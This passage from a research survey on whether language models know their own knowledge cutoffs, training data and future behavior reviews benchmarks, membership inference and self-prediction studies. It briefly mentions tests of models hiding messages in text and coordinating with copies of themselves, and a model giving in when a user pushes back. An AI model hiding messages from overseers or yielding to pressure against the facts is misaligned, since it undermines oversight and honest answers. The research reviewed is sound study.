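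GPT-5's claims are somewhat informative. Part of the gap between 95% and 61% comes from dates, because GPT-5 disclaimed nearly every controlled fact from after its effective cutoff. But when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the gap was still 18 percentage points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Two small Qwen models overclaimed instead, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts but scoring 36–37%.

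When GPT-5 denies knowing something and then answers correctly, the denial isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who can't name a share price may still recognize it among four options. GPT-5 may also remember prices from the months before and after and work out the one in between. This would help only with facts from its training period, so its low score on later facts (33% correct among those it said it didn't know) doesn't rule it out.

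Models' claims about what they know also depend heavily on the type of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them, and GPT-4o got 33% right but claimed to know none. Claims and accuracy were much closer for Fed decisions. A model could produce this pattern without access to its own memory, by applying a general rule that nobody remembers closing prices. Qian and colleagues didn't check whether another model's claims would predict GPT-5's accuracy just as well, so their results can't show that GPT-5 has privileged access to its own knowledge.

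The pretended date changed how often the models claimed prior knowledge but hardly affected their accuracy. GPT-5's claims fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%. Since one sentence in the prompt can nearly eliminate such claims, they are a poor guide to what a model has stored.

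The researchers took the effective cutoff to be the last quarter in which the model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters at a time, stayed above a threshold halfway between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the model's claim rate stayed above half its 2015–2020 level.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Claim boundary | Effective cutoff |
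|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none published | Jul 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |

GPT-5's four dates agree closely. Llama-3.3-70B continued to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance, and its stated cutoff is ten quarters after that drop in accuracy. Moving the thresholds from one half to one third barely changes the result for Llama, but it widens the gap between GPT-4o's two measured boundaries from one quarter to six. All four models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the table can't show whether the newest ones estimate their cutoffs more accurately.

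### Cutoffs measured with news stories

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used news instead of financial data. They selected 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered beforehand, about seven for each week. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used a statistical method to find dates when a model's average score changed abruptly. The method can find several drops in one model's scores.

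| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |

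The cutoff dates that models gave were more often too early than too late. Of the 34 models with a detectable drop, 20 gave a date before their last drop and nine gave one after it. For Grok 4, the developer's date was close to the measured one, while the model's own answer was about a year too early. Looking up the developer's stated cutoff or quizzing a model about events is generally a better way to find where its knowledge ends than asking it for a date.

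The two benchmarks place Llama-3.3-70B's effective cutoff about two years apart. It answered questions well about news up to early 2023, but its recall of monthly financial figures had broken down by mid-2021. This gap makes its claims in FinDendro less surprising, since Llama may estimate the period its training text covers fairly well but overestimate how many figures it retained from the end of that period. The gap also means that a model has no single effective cutoff. A model that dates itself by Variengien's method could get quite different answers from inflation figures than from headlines.

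A model's measured knowledge can also drop partly because the model is less willing to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its data includes some of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example. GPT-4o said there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, a month later than the official date, it correctly said that they met on November 15. The researchers caution that this could be a guess, since by October the press was already discussing a November meeting.

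### Why a model misjudges its cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A developer who collects web pages in December 2024 will find far more about 2022 than about the previous month, so a model trained on those pages will have less chance to learn recent facts. Claude Sonnet 4's scores are at least consistent with this, falling from an average of 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024.

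Pęzik and colleagues suggest instead that such steps mark separate stages of training. But in their data, eleven models from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023. It is unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same week. The shared drop could come from web data that they all use or from a change in the difficulty of the questions.

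Old text can also outnumber new text about the same subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and defined it separately for each source of text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's *perplexity* on them, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. This method needs access to token probabilities, so it doesn't work on most commercial models.

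RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it dated from before 2023. Most came from general web crawls, which pick up old copies of pages along with new ones. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly. By contrast, models trained on a dataset called the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia closely, because its makers had deliberately included that copy three times.

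Fine-tuning can teach a model to give a particular date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding out which year a model treats as current. The first was to ask it. The second was to give it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", for different years, and take the current year to be the first for which "is", "are" and "will" together were more probable as the next word than "was" and "were".

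In 13 models without post-training, this year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. The perplexity method was off by 2.7 years on the same models, though part of that error is presumably the real difference between stated and effective cutoffs that Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on sample conversations in which they had moved every year forward by 200. When asked, the model then gave the current year as 2223, although its grammar still implied 2022. Similarly, after suitable fine-tuning, stating a year in the system prompt changed the model's answer to exactly that year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its grammar in only 1.7%. So the model's weights contained a fairly good clue to when its training data ended, but its explicit answers did not depend on that clue.

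These experiments concern the current year, but a model's self-reported cutoff can also fail to match what it knows. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) documents that the prompt template for some Llama models automatically includes the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023". The Llama 3.1 models in LLMLagBench gave that date, though the last drops in their measured knowledge came in March and September 2023. The 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 both gave November 9, 2023, which looks like a memorized date because their measured knowledge ended in different months.

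Several models gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which is the stated cutoff of an early ChatGPT model. They may have learned it from ChatGPT's conversations, as models learn its name. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, whose template includes a line stating the model's cutoff. Either that line was missing when Pęzik and colleagues tested the model, or the model did not use it.

### How outsiders detect a training document

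A knowledge cutoff describes the training data as a whole. A model might also be able to infer whether a particular document was in that data, which matters to authors in copyright disputes and to researchers who worry that a model was trained on the answers to their tests.

For some models, outsiders can check whether a document was in the training data by searching that data. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a 52-terabyte index of the full pretraining data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, in which they can look up any passage. When a developer keeps the data private, outsiders have to infer from the model's behavior whether it was trained on a document. Researchers call this *membership inference*.

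The usual starting point is the *loss*, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. For a text x made up of n tokens, it is

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and its loss on a text is low when those probabilities are high. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss is some evidence that the model has seen the text. But predictable text, such as a cliché, can have a low loss even if the model hasn't seen it. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compare the loss with that of a second model to estimate how predictable the text is in general. Another is the Min-K% method, which averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that any text the model hasn't seen will contain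 a few words to which it gives low probability.

A model's loss is a weak test of whether an ordinary sentence was in its training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, studied OLMo 2 and Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public, and counted how often each test sentence occurred in it. For ordinary sentences from six novels, loss separated the originals from sentences outside the data with an AUC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. More copies didn't help, since sentences that occurred 1–9 times scored 0.66 and those that occurred 100–999 times scored 0.57. The AUC reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

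Nik Khah then ran the same sentences through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. The model that had seen a sentence more often in training tended to predict it relatively better, as expected if exposure matters, but the correlation was about −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. The effect may be stronger in frontier models, which are far larger. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest showed some signs of remembering the famous lines better.

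Many earlier successes seem to come from the choice of comparison texts. Nik Khah made most of the comparison sentences by changing one word of an original, and the original was more predictable to the models in over 90% of pairs. The advantage was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times, so it reflected the original author's better choice of word rather than memory. Replacing the edited versions of famous lines with newly written modern sentences raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, with the same model and the same original lines.

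Reciting a text is also not conclusive evidence that a model was trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could complete passages word for word after the researchers had removed every exact match from the training data. A model can learn the same words from near-duplicates, which makes it unclear whether the passage was "in" the data.

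Experimenters can use a linear probe to look for signs in a model's activations that a text was in its training data. To train the probe, they need examples of texts the model has and hasn't seen, which outsiders lack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, solved this problem by taking texts the model could not have seen and fine-tuning a copy of it on half of them. They trained the probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves, then applied it to the original model's activations on the texts they wanted to classify.

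On short Wikipedia texts, the probe reached an AUC of 0.70 with a Pythia model, and the best other method reached 0.66. On abstracts of scientific papers, with a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.60 and 0.56. But all the unseen abstracts were newer than the seen ones, so the probe might partly have detected newer topics. Liu and colleagues also ran a test that avoided this problem by taking seen and unseen items from the same sets of questions, and the AUC fell to 0.54 and 0.52. The model was small and had seen the items only once or twice in training, so a weak result was likely in any case.

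### Whether a model can report that it has seen a document

Liu and colleagues' probe worked better when they put the text in a question, such as whether the statement was correct, and read the activations just before the model answered. Some information about whether the text was in the training data may therefore be available as the model starts to reply. The researchers didn't ask the model whether it had seen the text, so the experiment can't show whether that information would have affected its answer.

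Asking a model outright whether a text was in its training data would not be enough to test its self-knowledge. It could say yes to the opening of *Moby Dick* because that passage is well known to be all over the internet, and no to an article about an event after its cutoff, but another model could give the same answers. In a multiple-choice test, such as the Data Contamination Quiz that Liu and colleagues mention, the model has to pick out the original of a text from altered versions. Nik Khah's results suggest that a model could often pass such a test by choosing the version that reads best.

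Researchers have also tested whether models remember a particular subject, rather than a particular text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) gives a model specific information about a person or thing and checks whether its answers reveal further details. This method needs only the model's written answers, but the person running the test draws the conclusion, and the model doesn't have to know anything about its training.

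No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model recognizes its own training text better than an outside model does. In a controlled experiment, researchers could write a few thousand passages in the same style on invented subjects and divide them at random into two sets. They would train one copy of a model on each set, varying how often each passage appears from once to several thousand times. They would then show both copies every passage and ask, in a fresh conversation, whether it had been in their training data.

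Because the division is random, a passage's style or fame doesn't indicate which set it belongs to. If A answers yes more often for the first set and B for the second, their answers must depend on what each has stored. If both answer yes to the same passages, their answers depend on the text itself. The researchers should also ask each model about the other's training data, and give both the same number of labeled examples to learn from, as Binder and colleagues did for self-prediction. Otherwise, A might fail only because it has never had to answer such a question.

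The loss and a linear probe would show how much information the models have available to report. If they separate the two sets well and the models' answers don't, the models contain information that their self-reports don't reflect. If the loss and probe also fail to separate the sets, the models' failure is no evidence against introspection, because there may be nothing for them to detect. Nik Khah's results make this the most likely outcome for small models when a document has only a few copies, as most do, so passages with a thousand or more copies would be the most informative.

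Even a clear success would fit awkwardly with Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, under which the outside model has all of the first model's training data and could look the passage up. The experiment would still show privileged access relative to an outsider who lacks that data, as nearly all users of commercial models do.

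## Predicting its own answers

Researchers have often compared how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behavior. Behavior is easier to study than training data because an experimenter can check any prediction by running the model on the prompt. Binder and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work builds on or disputes.

### Training models to forecast their own responses

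The researchers ask a model hypothetical questions about its own responses. For example, they give it the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second character of its response would be. In a separate conversation, they give the model only the unfinished sentence and record its response. If the response is "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". In other questions, the model predicts whether its next number in a sequence would be even, whether it would choose either B or D on a multiple-choice question, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

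The questions concern a property of the response, such as its second character, because a model could produce the response itself without any self-knowledge, by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and responding as usual. The models also have to give their predictions immediately, because if they could reason in writing, they could write out the response and read the character from it.

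Before fine-tuning, the models' forecasts were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers. The training questions came from six datasets and the test questions from six others. For example, a model trained to forecast the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia sentences was tested on the same task with lists of animals. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Because the training and test questions covered the same properties, the improvement shows that the skill transfers to new material, but not to new kinds of question.

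GPT-4o may have improved only because the 30,000 examples taught it some facts about its own habits. To check this, the researchers also trained models to predict each other's behavior. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. More examples would probably not have closed the gap between Llama and GPT-4o in predicting Llama, because when the researchers varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

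The forecasts also reflected information that the training examples left out. The examples recorded only the response a model was most likely to give, without its probability. Suppose a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecaster of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a test of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behavior cut it only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for other properties of Llama's responses.

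Binder and colleagues tested whether a model had just memorized a description of itself by changing its behavior after it had learned to predict that behavior. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. Where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The researchers consider this indirect evidence of introspection because they think another model would be unlikely to change in the same way after the same fine-tuning.

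### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While a model processes the question about the unfinished sentence, some of its layers might compute the word it would continue with, "Fuji", and later layers might then find the second letter. The model would use the same computation that normally produces "Fuji", without writing the word. This would explain why GPT-4o's forecasts followed its changed behavior, since fine-tuning that alters the computation would alter both the response and the forecast. It would also explain the good probability estimates, if the model computes several possible responses at once. The researchers did not look for this mechanism inside the models.

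The models' failures fit this explanation well. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. GPT-4o even failed to predict the third word of its output. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can't work out a whole review before it starts to answer.

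It should be similarly difficult for a model to predict whether it would change an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", because it would have to simulate its answer, the user's objection and its reply. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Llama had learned something true about how easily it gives in to users, but another model could learn the same thing from the same examples.

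Training models to predict their own answers also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of situational awareness, the models improved at predicting tokens, which resembles the training task, but did not improve consistently at anything else. They got no better at coordinating with copies of themselves or at hiding messages in text. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the skill the models acquired has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a sentence can just run it.

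*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes the Second Chance Game, a test of self-simulation that needs no fine-tuning. The researchers show a model a multiple-choice question from an earlier test, tell it that its previous answer was wrong, and ask it to choose a different one. They don't show it the previous answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid that. As a control, they tell the model that its answer was lost in transmission and ask it to choose again. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control, and the difference was generally largest for newer and larger models.

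A model could also change its answer without self-simulation, by choosing at random or picking an option to which it gives a low probability, but most of the results don't fit either explanation. On questions they had originally got wrong, most models' new answers were right more often than chance. When the four models with available probabilities changed an answer, they chose the option they had originally ranked second 44–73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three remaining options. It is harder to rule out that a model becomes less certain when told it was wrong, which would also favor its second choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 spread their probabilities more widely in the game, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 spread theirs less widely.

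### Whether similarity explains the self-advantage

Song and colleagues suggest that the self-advantage in Binder and colleagues' experiment may come from similarity between models. In their own grammar experiment, Song and colleagues compare the preference in a model's probabilities (ΔDirect) with the preference it states when asked (ΔMeta).

To measure ΔMeta, the researchers ask which of two numbered sentences is better. They then swap the sentences and ask again, so that a general preference for answering "1" cancels out. If p₁ is the prompt with the original order and p₂ is the prompt with the order swapped, then

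ΔMeta = ½ × [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

They then test what predicts the correlation between model A's ΔMeta and model B's ΔDirect across all pairings of their 21 models. In simplified form, the equation is

r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B)

Here similarity(A, B) is the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values, and same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would make c positive. In the grammar experiment, b was about 0.10, so more similar models predicted each other better, but c was negative. A model's correlation with itself was about 0.05 lower than the correlation for two different models would have been at the same similarity.

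If two models both know the right answer, they will agree, which makes self-knowledge hard to detect. In the word-prediction experiment, Song and colleagues therefore included two datasets that have no right answers, one of grammatical nonsense and one of random word sequences. They found no self-advantage on these datasets either, or when they considered only the largest models.

These results are good evidence that models don't automatically use their own probabilities when asked about language. They are weaker evidence against the result from Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict their own behavior. The questions also differ. A model can use its knowledge of grammar to answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" correctly even if it gives the worse sentence a higher probability, perhaps because the better one contains a rare word. For models with at least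 70 billion parameters, direct answers about grammar were more accurate than judgments based on their probabilities. Song and colleagues chose grammar judgments because linguists treat them as introspective when people make them, but as a model gets better at English, its answers may match its own probabilities less closely.

The objection still applies to the earlier experiment, because none of the models that Binder and colleagues compared is a near-copy of another. Lindsey takes a middle position, arguing that a model does predict itself better than other models predict it, because it has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the internal concepts it uses to process text. When Llama learns to predict its own behavior, it already has the relevant concepts, while GPT-4o, learning to predict Llama, has to approximate them with its own. A model can benefit from this without being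 aware of its own processing, so Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modeling rather than introspection.

This reply is compatible with Song and colleagues' findings, because two models that differ only in their random seed would probably develop similar abstractions and so share most of the advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

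### A wider test of self-modeling

A user is more likely to want to know what would change a model's answer than what the answer's second character would be. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behavior. They counted any accurate answer as self-modeling, whether it came from internal access or from general knowledge of language models. The prompts came from four public datasets of school math problems, programming exercises, potentially harmful requests and questions that test for social bias.

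Five of the tasks involve edits to a prompt. The model must say whether an edit would change its answer, estimate how often the edit would change it, choose the most influential of three edits, choose the most influential of three parts of the prompt, or write an edit that would change its answer. In the other four, the model predicts its full response, its chance of being correct, the confidence it would report, or how often its responses would have a certain feature, such as a loop in a computer program.

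When the answer is a probability, the score is 1 minus the squared error. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming exercise would use at least one built-in function from a list, but only one of its five solutions did. Its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

From this raw score, the researchers subtract what a constant guess would have earned:

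skill = score on the task − score of the best constant guess

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the constant guess, and the maximum is 1. The constant guess is hard to beat because it uses the model's true average behavior, which the model can't look up. A model could have useful information about individual prompts and still score below zero if its estimates are generally too high. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147.

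In one arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. But when the researchers showed them both versions and asked whether their answers would differ, both models said no, explaining that they would use the relationship stated in the problem and disregard the note.

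Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason and was right, since it changed its answer in only three of ten attempts. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because all three models described what a careful solver would do, and the prediction was wrong for the other two. The presentation of the note may also matter, because it looks like a trick when the two versions appear together. A model that meets the note in an ordinary problem may take it for a correction, as GPT-5.5 did in its reasoning on the original task.

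Claude made a similar mistake with a problem about a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the correct one, but Claude ignored it in all five attempts. When asked which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed, Claude chose this instruction. The request to give the time in hours was the part that mattered, because without it Claude usually answered in minutes.

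### Improving the forecasts with training

Zeng and colleagues trained three open models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. The questions came from about 100 other datasets. All three models improved, but the average skill overstates their self-knowledge. For two tasks, predicting a full response and writing an edit, the researchers set the baseline at zero, so any partial success counts as skill. Writing a successful edit can take very little self-knowledge. During training, one model changed a question about a society's first annual exhibition to ask about its second, which changed the answer.

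Separating those two tasks from the other seven gives a clearer picture:

| Average skill, before → after training | Two tasks with a zero baseline | Seven other tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 → 0.41 | −0.10 → 0.00 | −0.01 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.54 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 → 0.57 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

Training raised the models' average performance on the seven tasks with a meaningful baseline to the level of a constant guess. They did better at choosing the most influential of three edits, with skill between 0.07 and 0.11 after training.

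Some of the improvement also came from better formatting, because answers that the scoring program can't read get the lowest score. Better forecasts accounted for 88% of Qwen's gain in raw scores, which was the smallest, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's. More readable answers accounted for the rest.

Training a model to imitate correct forecasts, as Binder and colleagues did, worked worse than reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on one task, estimating how often an edit would change their answers, then tested them on all nine. Imitation lowered Llama's average skill to −0.07, partly because the model wrote gibberish on unfamiliar tasks, and lowered Qwen's to −0.02. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised them to 0.07 and 0.13. The training method may therefore partly explain why self-prediction training transferred so poorly in Binder and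 colleagues' study.

The researchers also trained the models on each other's behavior to test whether the trained models were using information about themselves that another model lacked. Qwen predicted how often edits would change Llama's answers better than Llama did. If Llama had privileged access to such information, it would tend to predict its own answers better than Qwen could. However, Qwen was much better at these tasks to begin with, which could hide a small advantage Llama had in predicting itself.

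Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. In predicting Qwen's behavior, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS 0.067. In predicting GPT-OSS's behavior, GPT-OSS had a skill of 0.125 and Qwen 0.085. Binder and colleagues count this two-way pattern as evidence of introspection. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behavior is its own, and that better self-modeling need not come from privileged access.

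Karvonen and colleagues found a clearer tie between self-prediction and prediction by another model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Training substantially improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

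The main evidence on the other side is the advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, though similarity within model families might account for it. For models that reason in writing, some of the advantage could come from that reasoning, which an outside explainer doesn't see. But Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing, had the advantage too.

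Self-simulation may explain why the self-advantage appears in some experiments and not others. It would help a model predict a single short response, but would be much less useful for comparing its responses to two prompts over many attempts. It would help even less in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, where models predicted their own average behavior across many prompts no better than other models predicted it. Blandfort and Pawar also consider other models' predictions a stronger control than those of a rival model that learns to imitate the target from limited examples, as GPT-4o did with Llama.

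### Knowing in advance whether an answer will be right

If a model could predict its own mistakes, users would know when to trust it. Binder and colleagues cite an early study that tested models around the level of GPT-3 and found mixed but generally positive evidence that a model predicts its own mistakes better than other models do.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more negative conclusion with newer models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each to predict whether itself and the other would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, because it knows more of the material and can grade the answers. When the researchers hid the answers to remove this advantage, the two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's accuracy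 and at predicting Qwen's. In one comparison, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

This tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it will be right would be just as accurate. Two forecasters who can't beat that constant guess may still have different information that their accuracy doesn't show.

Another of their comparisons uses AUC, which a constant guess can't inflate, but here the predictors saw the answers. Without any training, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence in Llama-3.1-8B's answers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Llama's own confidence did (0.833 against 0.805). For Gemma3-27B's answers, Gemma's own confidence did slightly better than Qwen's (0.738 against 0.725).

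A record of past performance clearly helped. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models, and it was better at judging whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct than a version trained on Llama's record alone (AUC 0.890 against 0.857). The other models' records helped because much of what makes a question difficult is the same for every model.

That shared difficulty can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for it with linear probes on a model's activations at the end of a question, before it answers. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly, one using its own activations and the others using different models' activations. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.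 Gemma-2-9B's activations were the best predictor of its own accuracy, but they were also often the best outside predictor of the other models' accuracy.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A probe on one model's activations could therefore predict another model's success by predicting the first model's. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

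On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its factual accuracy better than any other model's did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score. There was no advantage in math, which makes sense if success on a factual question depends partly on what a particular model has memorized, while success on a math problem depends mostly on how hard the problem is. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it comes from recalling memorized facts.

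Restricting the test to disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to rely on signs that its own model knows the answer, those signs will mislead it. But this can only happen if models' activations contain information about their own knowledge, so it doesn't undermine the basic finding.

Such information may reflect how familiar the model is with the subject rather than a check on its answer. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the factual questions to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy, which suggests that they rely heavily on this familiarity. Lindsey describes earlier work in which the mechanism a model used to recognize whether it knew about a person or thing seemed to operate separately from the one that retrieved the facts.

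A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. The Delegate Game, also from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, tests whether models act on information about their own accuracy. After seeing how well a teammate did on earlier questions, a model can answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. If it delegates the right questions, the team will score higher than the model does alone. Eight of 11 models managed this on hard multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions without answer options.

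Some models failed because they passed on too many or too few questions, even though their choices were informative. The researchers therefore also correlated each model's decision to answer a question with whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. Most models had a significant correlation on each of the four sets of questions, but the highest was only 0.32. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model chose to answer exactly those questions it had earlier answered correctly.

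A model could do some of this by detecting surface features, such as the length of a question. After the researchers controlled for several of these features, Grok 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 still had significant results on all four sets. Other features could explain the remaining effect. A stronger control would be to have a second model predict which questions the first would get wrong, because this would cover any feature of the question that both models can detect. The models also seemed to pass on questions because the questions looked difficult, even when those signs of difficulty did not predict the models' own mistakes.

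## Describing behavior acquired through fine-tuning

Self-prediction experiments have trouble separating what a model knows about itself from what is true of models in general. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model to have an unusual tendency and then asking the model about it.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risk. Each training example offered a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward, and gave the risky option as the answer. No example labeled either option as risky. Lindsey recounts that a model replied "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. This is *behavioral self-awareness*, a fine-tuned model's ability to describe a tendency it learned from examples that never named the tendency. It is also a case of out-of-context reasoning,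 since the prompt contains none of the training examples.

Someone who has the model but not its fine-tuning data can learn something true about that data from the reply "risk-seeking", but the reply leaves out nearly everything else. A model could learn to take risks from examples about lotteries, investments or house purchases, and the reply doesn't indicate which, how many examples there were or who wrote them.

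Models do badly when asked about the documents they were fine-tuned on. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of small Qwen and Gemma models, each on 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. They asked each copy which headline it had trained on, and another model turned the reply into a guess at the headline. The guesses averaged 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. The stories never included the headline itself, but a model that knew roughly what it had learned could still have mentioned a boat race.

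### Self-ratings after harmful fine-tuning

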